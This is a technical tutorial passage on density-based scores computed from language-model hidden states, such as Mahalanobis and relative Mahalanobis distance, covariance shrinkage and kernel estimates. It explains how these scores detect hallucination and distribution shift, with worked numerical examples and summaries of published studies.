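# Density scores on hidden states for detecting hallucination and distribution shift in generative language models

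## What a density score measures and why it needs only one pass

A generative language model produces text one word fragment at a time, for example to answer a question, summarize an article or translate a French sentence. The output is sometimes false or makes claims that the source text does not support, and researchers call both failures hallucination. Users also give these models inputs that differ from the training data. This difference is called distribution shift, and such inputs are called out-of-distribution. Output quality tends to drop on them, often with no visible sign.

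A density score may warn of hallucination or distribution shift. To process text, a model computes long vectors called hidden states. The score measures how improbable these vectors are under a probability distribution fitted to the hidden states of a reference set, a collection of texts that defines what counts as normal. A higher score means a more unusual text. The technique began with image classifiers in 2018, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) extended it to models that write summaries and translations. Much of its appeal is that it needs no second pass through the model, because the hidden states already exist once the model has produced its output.

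### From text to hidden states

These models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives their full computation in pseudocode. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are short words such as "is" or fragments such as "ing" and "pre". The model looks up a vector for each token and combines it with information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step compares each token's vector with those of the tokens in its context, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and mixes in information from the context in proportion to those weights. A small feed-forward network then transforms the result.

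A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that the layer outputs for that token. In the translation model of Ren and colleagues, it consists of 512 numbers. Because of the attention steps, the vector carries information about the surrounding text as well as the word, so "bank" has different hidden states in sentences about rivers and loans. After the last layer, one more step converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks the next output token from that distribution.

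The first studies of density scores for generation used encoder-decoder summarizers and translators, which have two stacks of layers. The encoder processes the source text, and each source token can attend to all the others. The decoder produces the output, and its tokens attend to earlier output tokens and, through cross-attention, to the encoder's hidden states. The input and output therefore have hidden states from separate stacks. A chat model is usually decoder-only, with a single stack that processes the prompt and answer as one sequence. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last prompt token is the first whose hidden state can draw on the whole prompt. The answer's hidden states depend on both the prompt and the answer.

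### Likelihood and sampling

The cheapest warning signal comes from the model's own probabilities. For an input $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens, the sequence likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each token in turn:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the output tokens before position $t$. The product shrinks with every token, so long outputs get low values merely for being long. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging the logarithms:

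$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right)$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 have a likelihood of 0.04 and a perplexity of about 2.9, as if the model had chosen each token from 2.9 equally likely candidates. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a survey by Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), lists the average log probability of the tokens as a separate method, length-normalized scoring. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of that average, so both rank outputs by confidence in the same order.

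Both quantities can be unreliable on shifted inputs. Ren and colleagues trained a summarizer on BBC articles and found that its perplexity was lower on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on BBC articles. Both quantities also conflate uncertainty about facts with variation in wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" split the probability of one correct answer, so each has a lower probability than the meaning they share.

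Sampling-based detectors address the wording problem by generating several answers to the same prompt and measuring how far they disagree. The best known is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and use a language model to check which of them entail each other. Two answers that each imply the other go into the same cluster. In the discrete version of the method, for which *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, gives the formula, the probability $p_k$ of a cluster is its share of the sampled answers, and the score is the entropy over the $M$ clusters:

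$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \log p_k$$

Ten differently worded answers that all name Canberra as the capital of Australia form one cluster, with an entropy of 0. Six answers naming Canberra and four naming Sydney give an entropy of 0.67, using natural logarithms. Ten answers naming Sydney also give 0, even though they are all wrong. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, and do not expect to catch mistakes that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained a common misconception. The method needs ten generations per question, plus the entailment checks.

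### Unusual, poor and false

A detector's score is easy to over-interpret, because an unusual input, a poor output and a false output are different things, and one can occur without another even in an ordinary exchange. Suppose a user asks a chat model "What is the capital of Australia?" and it replies "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The question is common and the reply is fluent, brief and relevant, but false. If another user asks the same question in broad Scots with half the vowels missing and the model replies "Canberra", the input is unusual but the output is good.

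An output can also be poor without being false. When Ren and colleagues gave CNN articles to a summarizer trained on BBC articles, it often produced "All images are copyrighted", which may well be true but is useless as a summary. Falsity can mean a lack of factuality or a lack of faithfulness, a distinction Kang and colleagues draw. A summary that adds a correct date missing from the article is factual but unfaithful to its source, so whether it counts as a hallucination depends on the study's criterion.

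A density score measures only how unusual a text is, because it compares hidden states with other hidden states and uses no facts about Australia. It can flag poor or false output only to the extent that models do worse where their hidden states are unusual. The copyright notice is an example of this link, and the Sydney reply shows how it could fail. Experiments are needed to determine how often each happens.

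### The score itself

To build a density score, an engineer runs the model over the reference set, records the hidden states and fits a distribution to them. This involves four choices. The first is the type of distribution. Most studies use a Gaussian, the many-dimensional bell curve, in which case the score amounts to a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the reference mean relative to the spread of the reference data. The second is which hidden states to use. They may come from the input or the output, from all tokens or a few, and from any layer. The third is the reference set, which matters because a question that is unusual compared with news articles may be typical of exam papers. The fourth is how to combine the scores into one number, since an answer of 30 tokens from a model with 32 layers has 960 hidden states.

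All the fitting happens before the detector is used. The model then generates its answer as usual, and the detector evaluates the fitted density at hidden states already in memory. "One pass" here means one generation, which takes a step for every output token. A score on the input alone is ready before the first output token. Ren and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) rates density methods low in both computation and memory use, and semantic entropy high in computation.

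A density score needs only one pass, but the operator must have access to the model's hidden states, which an online service that returns only text does not provide. The method also requires reference texts, which perplexity and semantic entropy do not need.

### From image classifiers to text generation

The idea goes back to Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, who wanted image classifiers to reject pictures unlike their training data. A classifier's output probabilities are unreliable for this because they can be high for images far from anything in the training set. Lee and colleagues instead fitted a Gaussian to the network's internal vectors for each image class, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes, and scored a new image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. In one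 comparison, at a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images, their method detected 90.9% of the unfamiliar ones, while the best earlier method detected 45.6%. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, applied the same score to transformers that sort users' requests to a dialogue system by intent. Training had drawn the requests for each known intent into a dense cluster, and requests the system wasn't built to handle fell outside these clusters, though not always far enough to be detected. For example, the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message" because the system had an intent for sending texts. Text generation has no classes to measure distances from, so Ren and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to all inputs and another to all outputs, and improved the result by subtracting the distance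 to a broad background collection. For recent decoder-only models, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, scored individual tokens because density scores for whole texts had done worse than trivial baselines at picking out bad answers.

The four studies made the four choices as follows.

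| Study | Density | Hidden states | Reference set | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | One Gaussian per class, common covariance | Several depths of an image network | Labelled training images | Weighted sum over layers |
| Podolskiy and colleagues | One Gaussian per intent, common covariance | One vector per request | Labelled training requests | None needed |
| Ren and colleagues | One Gaussian each for inputs and outputs, minus a background term | Last encoder layer, last decoder layer | Training inputs and their human-written outputs | Average of the token vectors, then one score |
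| Vazhentsev and colleagues | One Gaussian per layer, with or without a background term | Every generated token, all layers | Tokens from answers that passed a quality check | Average of the token scores, then a regression over layers |

### How studies grade a detector

Four measures recur in the results. An invented example with four summaries shows how three of them work. The quality column might come from human raters or from an automatic comparison with a reference summary.

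| Summary | Uncertainty score | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 3 | 0.8 |
| C | 2 | 0.4 |
| D | 4 | 0.2 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. It needs a yes-or-no label, so here a summary counts as bad, and therefore positive, if its quality is below 0.5. That makes C and D bad and A and B good, which gives four pairs of one bad and one good summary. The bad summary scores higher in every pair except C and B, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score negative cases above positive ones. If the cut-off moves to 0.9, only A is good, and the same four scores give an AUROC of 1. Vashurin and colleagues object to using AUROC for graded quality because researchers have set the cut-off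 rather arbitrarily and results from different papers are hard to compare. Tests for distribution shift avoid this problem because the label is the dataset an input came from.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of the positives, so lower is better. It can show differences that are hard to see in AUROC. On CLINC150, a collection of requests with 150 known intents, Podolskiy and colleagues used the language model RoBERTa and got an AUROC of 98.4% with the Mahalanobis distance and 97.1% with the classifier's highest class probability. The FPR95 values were 6.8% and 11.6%, so the distance cut false alarms by about two fifths. Even 6.8% can be a lot when shifted inputs are rare. If 10 requests in 1,000 were out of domain, the detector would raise about 67 false alarms to catch nine or ten of them. These figures count out-of-domain requests as positives.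 Lee and colleagues count familiar images as positives, so their false positives are foreign images that the detector accepts as familiar.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) suits selective generation, in which a system shows an output only when its uncertainty score is low enough. One rejects the outputs one by one, the most uncertain first, and records the average quality of those that remain. The curve of these averages has an area, and PRR compares it with the areas for random rejection and for a perfect ordering, the oracle:

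$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

In the example, rejecting by score removes D, then B, then C, and the average quality of what remains is 0.60, 0.73, 0.70 and 1.00. The oracle order is D, C, B, which gives 0.60, 0.73, 0.90 and 1.00. Random rejection leaves the expected average at 0.60 throughout. If we take each curve's mean height as its area, the PRR is (0.758 − 0.600) / (0.808 − 0.600), or 0.76. A negative PRR means that random rejection would have worked better.

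Kendall rank correlation needs no cut-off either. It is the number of pairs of outputs that two rankings order alike, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. The four summaries make six pairs. The uncertainty score gives the worse summary the higher value in every pair except B and C, so the correlation between uncertainty and poor quality is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Studies that correlate uncertainty with good quality report the same figure with a minus sign. Vashurin and colleagues prefer PRR to rank correlations, which give little indication of how much quality a user gains by acting on the score.

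Any measure based on output quality has the faults of its quality metric. ROUGE-L, a common metric for summaries, counts the words that an output shares with a reference text in the same order. It gives a high score to an answer that differs from the reference only by a "not", so a detector that correctly flagged that answer would lose credit. Vashurin and colleagues therefore also use AlignScore, in which a second language model compares the meaning of the two texts. Under AlignScore, the detector would gain credit for flagging the answer.

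## Gaussian scores and the relative Mahalanobis distance

The density is usually a Gaussian because fitting one requires only the mean of the reference set's hidden states and their covariance matrix, which measures how much they vary in each direction. The resulting Mahalanobis distance (MD) tends to miss mild shifts. A common remedy is to subtract from it the distance to a background collection, which gives the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD).

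### Fitting the Gaussian and scoring a vector

Suppose we represent each text by one vector of $d$ numbers, such as the average of its tokens' last-layer hidden states. The procedure has three steps.

1. Run the model over $n$ reference texts and record their vectors $z_1, \dots, z_n$.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^T$$

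3. For a new text with vector $z$, compute the distance:

$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each of the $d$ numbers, and the other entries show which numbers rise and fall together. When $d$ is 1, MD is the square of the z-score, the number of standard deviations between a value and the mean. In higher dimensions, the inverse covariance applies a similar scaling, so a displacement from the mean adds more to MD in directions where the reference texts hardly vary than in directions where they vary widely. Many textbooks take the square root of this quantity, but the studies of text generators leave it squared, which doesn't change the ranking.

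The formula comes from the Gaussian density $p$. Taking its logarithm at $z$ and multiplying by −2 gives

$$-2\log p(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z) + \log|\Sigma| + d\log(2\pi)$$

where $|\Sigma|$ is the determinant of the covariance matrix, a measure of its overall spread. The last two terms are the same for every text. Ranking texts by MD therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how improbable they are under the fitted Gaussian.

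A raw MD means little until one knows $d$. If a new vector comes from a distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, its expected MD is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MD}(z)] = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[(z-\mu)(z-\mu)^T\right]\right) = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma) = d$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each dimension contributes 1 on average. If the distribution is also Gaussian, the standard deviation of MD is $\sqrt{2d}$. For hidden states of 512 numbers, a normal text should score about 512, give or take 32, so 530 is unremarkable and 700 is far outside the usual range. Very low values are just as rare. A vector exactly at the mean has an MD of 0 and passes as perfectly normal, although almost no reference text comes anywhere near it.

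### Subtracting a background

Background terms were in use before they were applied to Gaussian scores. Work on likelihood ratios in 2019 showed that the raw density from a generative model can fail to detect out-of-distribution inputs, and that dividing it by the density under a background model helps. Podolskiy and colleagues used such a ratio as a baseline for dialogue requests. They trained one language model on ordinary requests and a second on the same requests with random noise added, then scored each input by the ratio of the two likelihoods.

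Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, brought the ratio to the internal vectors of classifiers. They kept one Gaussian per class, added a background Gaussian fitted to all the training data regardless of class, and subtracted the background distance from each class distance. The smallest difference was the score. For text generators, which have no classes, Ren and colleagues took the background from a separate, much broader collection of web text:

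$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z), \qquad \mathrm{MD}_0(z) = (z-\mu_0)^T\,\Sigma_0^{-1}\,(z-\mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of the background vectors. Inputs and outputs each have their own pair of Gaussians. For outputs, the reference Gaussian comes from summaries or translations that people wrote, while the background Gaussian comes from text that the model generated for the background inputs, so the background collection needs no human-written outputs. Ren and colleagues also expected the model's output to be worse on unfamiliar material, which would increase the contrast between the two Gaussians.

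A two-dimensional example shows what the subtraction does. The reference and background Gaussians both have mean (0, 0) and no correlation between the axes. The reference Gaussian has variance 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, while the background Gaussian has variance 4 along both.

| Point | MD | MD to background | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 16/4 = 4 | 16/4 = 4 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1/0.25 = 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3.75 |

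Both points lie two standard deviations from the reference mean, so MD treats them as equally unusual. But background text varies just as much as reference text along the first axis, so a large value there is no evidence that a text comes from outside the reference set. Along the second axis the reference texts keep close together while background texts spread widely. The point (0, 1) is odd for a reference text and ordinary for a background text. For a general point the score works out as

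$$\mathrm{RMD}(x_1, x_2) = \left(\tfrac{1}{4}-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)x_1^2 + \left(4-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)x_2^2 = 3.75\,x_2^2$$

and the first coordinate drops out completely.

The gain is small with one shared direction. If reference and background vectors follow these two Gaussians, MD separates them with an AUROC of 0.83 and RMD with 0.84. The gain grows with the number of shared directions, because each adds random variation to MD. Ren, Fort and colleagues simulated this with vectors of 1,024 numbers, only the first of which was informative. In that dimension, the two familiar classes had means of −1 and 1, and the foreign data had means of −3 and 3. The standard deviation was 0.25 throughout. A foreign vector is about eight standard deviations from the nearest class, which adds 64 to its MD. The other 1,023 dimensions add about 1,023 to every vector's MD, with a standard deviation of 45, which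 can easily hide a difference of 64. MD's AUROC was only 0.8313. RMD separated the data perfectly, because the class and background Gaussians are nearly identical in the uninformative dimensions and their contributions cancel.

Ren, Fort and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real network. Any covariance matrix has $d$ perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the data are uncorrelated. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$ and $l_j$ is the displacement of $z$ from the mean in that direction, then

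$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

Ren, Fort and colleagues computed these terms for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and tested it with pictures from the similar set CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 pictures had clearly larger terms in the 120 directions of greatest variance. In the remaining directions the two sets had similar terms, but these directions contributed much of the total distance. Subtracting the background distance reduced their contribution almost to zero and raised the AUROC from 74.98% to 81.08%. The researchers expected text models to have such uninformative directions too, but they broke down the distances in this way only for image features.

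Their results for text show when the subtraction helps. On the CLINC150 requests, with vectors from the pre-trained language model BERT, the AUROC rose from 75.48% with MD to 91.98% with RMD. After further training on the intent labels, MD reached 97.92% and RMD 97.62%. They conjecture that training on labels had made most of the features informative, so there was little left to remove. A summarizer or chat model never learns to sort its inputs into labelled classes, so BERT without label training is the closer analogy.

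RMD was also steadier during training. For a classifier of bacterial DNA, MD's AUROC fell from 66.19% after 50,000 training steps to 53.10% after 500,000, even though the classifier's test accuracy improved from 82.20% to 85.71%. RMD's AUROC rose along with the accuracy and finished at 68.98%.

The move from classifiers to text generators removed one safeguard. In the classifier version, the background Gaussian covers the same data as the class Gaussians, and its covariance equals the covariance within classes plus the covariance between class means, so it can never be narrower than a class Gaussian in any direction. A background Gaussian fitted to a separate web corpus can be narrower than the reference Gaussian. Suppose that in some direction the reference variance is 4, the background variance is 1, and both means are 0. A vector at 10 in that direction contributes 100/4 − 100/1 = −75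 to RMD. This contribution makes the vector look exceptionally normal, although it lies five standard deviations from the reference mean, because it lies ten from the background mean. RMD measures which of the two collections a text resembles more, so a text unlike both can get a low score.

### The missing log-determinants

RMD is almost a likelihood ratio, but not quite. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, write out the difference. With $p$ for the reference density and $p_0$ for the background density, and with the sign that makes high scores unusual, it is

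$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = 2\log\frac{p_0(z)}{p(z)} + \log|\Sigma_0| - \log|\Sigma|$$

The two log-determinants do not depend on $z$, so omitting them leaves the ranking of texts unchanged, and with it AUROC, FPR95, PRR and rank correlation. However, it moves the point where the two densities are equal from zero to $\log|\Sigma_0| - \log|\Sigma|$. Ren and colleagues suggest reading a negative RMD as a sign that a text is relatively in-domain and a positive one as a sign that it is out-of-distribution, which would be right if the two densities were equal at RMD = 0.

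In the example, $|\Sigma|$ is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and $|\Sigma_0|$ is 4 × 4 = 16, so the likelihoods are equal when RMD is log 16, or about 2.77. RMD equals $3.75\,x_2^2$, which is never negative, so the sign rule would place no vectors in the reference domain. The correct boundary is at $x_2 = \pm 0.86$. About 91% of reference vectors and 33% of background vectors fall inside it.

The discrepancy can be much larger in a real hidden state. Suppose the means are equal, $d$ is 512 and the background variance is twice the reference variance in every direction. Reference texts have an average RMD of 512 − 256 = 256, and background texts average 1,024 − 512 = 512. The two likelihoods are equal at an RMD of 512 × log 2, or about 355. The score separates the two groups well, but almost all reference texts score far above zero.

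An operator who needs a cut-off can restore the log-determinants or, more simply, score held-out normal texts and use, for example, the 95th percentile of their scores. Even the point of equal likelihood is the right cut-off only if the two kinds of text are equally common and the two kinds of mistake equally serious. Linderman and colleagues make the dependence on frequency explicit by relating RMD to a Dirichlet process mixture, a clustering model that always reserves some probability for a new cluster. They prove that, when the background is much broader than the clusters and each cluster has many examples, half the corrected RMD closely tracks the log-odds that a vector belongs to a new cluster. The cut-off depends on a parameter that controls the model's prior probability of a new cluster.

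The $\log|\Sigma|$ term affects the ranking when a detector compares scores from several reference Gaussians with different covariances, for example to find the domain closest to a text. The determinant is smaller for a compact domain than for a diffuse one, so the comparison must include the term. Classifiers that use one covariance for all classes can omit it because it is the same for each class.

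### Logistic regression as a special case

One could also detect shift by training a classifier to tell reference vectors from background vectors. Ren and colleagues tried this with logistic regression as a rival to RMD, and they show that the two are related. If both kinds of text are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that $z$ is a background vector:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{background}\mid z)}{P(\text{reference}\mid z)} = \log\frac{p_0(z)}{p(z)} = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{RMD}(z) + \frac{1}{2}\left(\log|\Sigma| - \log|\Sigma_0|\right)$$

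Now let the two covariances be equal. The log-determinants cancel. Expanding the two distances produces the term $z^T\Sigma^{-1}z$ twice with opposite signs, so it cancels as well, and what remains is linear in $z$:

$$\beta^T z + \beta_0, \qquad \beta = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_0 - \mu), \qquad \beta_0 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\mu^T\Sigma^{-1}\mu - \mu_0^T\Sigma^{-1}\mu_0\right)$$

This is the form of a logistic regression, which learns $\beta$ and $\beta_0$ directly from labelled vectors without estimating a covariance.

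Separate covariances add the quadratic term $\frac{1}{2}z^T(\Sigma^{-1} - \Sigma_0^{-1})z$, so the score can reflect differences in spread as well as in mean, and the boundary can curve around the reference data. In the worked example, the two means coincide, so $\beta$ is zero and no linear score can exceed an AUROC of 0.5. RMD reaches 0.84 there entirely because of the quadratic term. A linear score also keeps falling as a vector moves away from the background side, even when the vector is far from the reference texts.

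The drawback of RMD is the number of quantities to estimate. For vectors of 512 numbers, a logistic regression has 513 parameters, while RMD needs two covariance matrices with 131,328 distinct entries each.

### Estimating a covariance in high dimension

The quality of the fit depends on the number of reference vectors per dimension. Even when the data is Gaussian, the estimated covariance overfits the reference vectors. If the covariance matrix is invertible, these vectors have an average MD of exactly $d$. A fresh vector from the same Gaussian has an expected MD of $d(n+1)/(n-d-2)$, which can be much higher. For $d = 512$, the values are as follows.

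| Reference vectors | Average MD of the reference vectors | Expected MD of a fresh normal vector |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 512 | 3,578 |
| 1,000 | 512 | 1,055 |
| 5,000 | 512 | 571 |
| 100,000 | 512 | 515 |

A cut-off chosen on the same 1,000 reference vectors used to fit the Gaussian would therefore flag almost every new text, normal or not, so the cut-off must be set on separate texts. Unequal sample sizes also distort RMD. With 1,000 reference vectors and 100,000 background vectors from the same distribution, a new vector from that distribution would have an expected RMD of about 540 rather than 0. Ren and colleagues used equal sample sizes for the two Gaussians, with 10,000 documents each for summarization and 100,000 sentence pairs each for translation.

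The errors in the estimated covariance matrix that cause this inflation also harm the ranking, which the inflation alone would not. With 1,000 vectors of 512 numbers and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the variances along the eigenvectors of the estimated matrix range from about 0.08 to 2.9. MD divides by these variances, so the direction with the lowest estimate gets about 12 times its proper weight. The estimated matrix is nearly singular, and directions whose estimated variance is low only by chance dominate its inverse and add noise to the score.

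The covariance matrix has no inverse when there are fewer vectors than dimensions. Estimated from $n$ vectors, it has a rank of at most $n - 1$, so the remaining directions have an estimated variance of zero. A common workaround is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix in the directions with some variance and gives the others a weight of zero. The distance then ignores deviations in the zero-variance directions, which should be the most suspicious because the reference vectors don't vary there. For example, if all the reference points lie on the horizontal axis with their mean at the origin, the point (0, 100) has an MD of 0, although nothing in the reference set resembles it.

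In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) measured how much a poor covariance estimate hurts MD. They trained RoBERTa, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions, on five examples for each of the 12 intents in ROSTD, a set of dialogue requests. With a covariance computed from those 60 examples, MD reached an AUROC of 84.98%. When they kept the same trained model but computed the covariance from the full training set of about 30,000 requests, the AUROC rose to 98.92%. Since the model was unchanged, the lower score was due to the poor covariance estimate rather than uninformative hidden states. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 vectors, when the covariance matrix was still singular.

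Studies of large generators can also easily fit density scores on fewer examples than the hidden states have dimensions. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which presents a software library of uncertainty scores, describes density methods fitted on 1,000 random training examples for the seven-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna v1.5 and Llama 2. The hidden states of these models have 4,096 dimensions. With one averaged vector per example, the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,097 directions. A weak result for MD could then be due to the fit as much as to the hidden states.

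### Shrinkage and dimension reduction

Shrinkage repairs the matrix by mixing it with a simpler one:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/d$ is the average variance, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Each eigenvector keeps its direction, but its variance moves towards the average. A variance of zero becomes $\alpha$ times the average, so the inverse exists and the empty directions count again. The Ledoit-Wolf method chooses $\alpha$ from the data to minimize the expected squared error of the matrix. A cruder alternative keeps only the diagonal of $\Sigma$ and ignores all correlations. Talur and colleagues compared these options, with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1 for plain shrinkage, and averaged the AUROC over 20 random training sets:

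| Requests | Vectors for the covariance | Full covariance | Diagonal only | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, merged into 3 intents | 15 | 71.39% | 94.79% | 94.94% |
| SNIPS, 5 intents | 25 | 76.63% | 90.46% | 90.23% |
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 60 | 85.13% | 93.87% | 94.39% |
| CLINC150, 5 examples per intent | 750 | 94.34% | 94.42% | 94.84% |
| CLINC150, 10 examples per intent | 1,500 | 96.07% | 95.73% | 96.05% |

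Shrinkage helps most when there are fewest vectors and makes no difference at 1,500 vectors, about twice the number of dimensions. On ROSTD with 12 intents, the classifier's highest class probability reached 92.13%. The Mahalanobis distance did worse than that without shrinkage and better with it. Ledoit-Wolf came within 0.1 points of the fixed $\alpha$ in every row. The diagonal matrix also did well, which suggests that a few dozen vectors carry little usable information about correlations. However, all these vectors come from a model trained to separate intents, and a generator's hidden states may behave differently.

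Shrinkage works poorly when a few directions have much larger variances than the rest. Suppose one direction out of 100 has a variance of 1,000 and the other 99 have a variance of 1. The average is about 11, so shrinkage with $\alpha$ = 0.1 raises the 99 ordinary variances from 1 to about 2, which halves the contribution of those directions to the squared distance. The diagonal matrix avoids this if the high-variance direction coincides with one coordinate of the hidden state, but not if it is spread over many.

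The other remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions before fitting. Principal component analysis keeps the $k$ directions of greatest variance and drops the rest, which are the hardest to estimate. *LM-Polygraph* includes a score of this type called robust density estimation. After reducing the dimensions, this score estimates the covariance with the minimum covariance determinant method, which uses the most compact subset of the reference vectors so that a few outliers cannot inflate the estimate.

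Dropping directions can help for the same reason as subtracting a background. Ren, Fort and colleagues tried every possible number $k$ of directions to keep when comparing CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10. The AUROC peaked at 79.72% with 76 directions and declined as they added more. RMD did slightly better, at 81.08%, and has no $k$ to choose. Finding the best $k$ requires testing on foreign data, which an operator may not have. Variance is also an unreliable guide to which directions matter. In the worked example, keeping only the direction of greatest variance leaves the first axis. The point (4, 0) then keeps its MD of 4, while the MD of (0, 1), the point that the background comparison singles out, drops to 0.

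### Reference sets with several clusters

More data and better estimators do not help if the reference vectors are not Gaussian. Suppose half of them lie around −5 and half around 5 on a line, each group with a variance of 1. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of 26. A vector at 0, between the groups, gets an MD of 0, while a vector at the centre of either group gets 0.96, so the detector rates a text unlike anything in the reference set as more normal than a typical member.

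Hidden states can cluster this tightly, at least after training on labels. Podolskiy and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the intents of the CLINC150 requests and measured the cosine similarity of its vectors, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.96 between requests and the centre of their own intent and 0 between the centres of different intents. If the data has labels, one can fit a Gaussian to each cluster, but otherwise one Gaussian has to cover everything. Ren, Fort and colleagues found that a single Gaussian worked less well on images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, a single Gaussian over all 100 classes had an AUROC of 52.88%, barely above chance, compared with 74.91% for one Gaussian per class. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the figures were 83.81% and 88.49%. A reference set for a text generator usually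 has no labels, so a single Gaussian could also work less well on a set that mixes news, recipes and program code. A narrow set, such as BBC articles alone, is less likely to have this problem.

Even separate Gaussians may be too simple if they share a covariance. Linderman and colleagues used vectors from an image transformer to compare the covariances of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet image collection, and found that they differ by more than sampling error can explain. Some classes are more spread out than average in nearly all directions. Estimating each matrix separately would again leave too little data for each one, so they let each class have its own covariance but pull it towards the common one, with a strength learned from the data. The full matrices could still overfit, so they added a version with diagonal matrices.

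Other density estimates, such as kernel or nearest-neighbour methods, avoid the Gaussian assumption altogether, but their flexibility does not guarantee a better detector. Ren, Fort and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with a small neural density model on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and obtained an AUROC of 76.10% without a background term and 78.34% with one, compared with 81.01% for the Gaussian RMD.

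## Kernel, nearest-neighbour and other density estimates

A single Gaussian models the region of normal texts as one ellipsoid. More flexible methods let the reference vectors determine the region's shape, so they can handle separate clusters and curved regions. But they have their own settings, which are difficult to choose in thousands of dimensions.

### Kernel densities and the bandwidth

A kernel density estimate places a small bump on every reference vector and averages the bumps. With Gaussian bumps, the estimated density at a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers is

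$$\hat p(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{(2\pi h^2)^{d/2}}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

and $-\log \hat p(z)$ serves as the density score. The bandwidth $h$ is the width of each bump. In the earlier example of two groups around −5 and 5, a single Gaussian rated the empty midpoint as more normal than the centre of either group. A kernel estimate with $h = 1$ and plenty of reference vectors gives each centre about 260 times the density of the midpoint. If $h$ is 20, the bumps merge into a single hill and the old error returns. If $h$ is tiny, the bumps become isolated spikes, and a perfectly normal vector that falls between two of them looks improbable.

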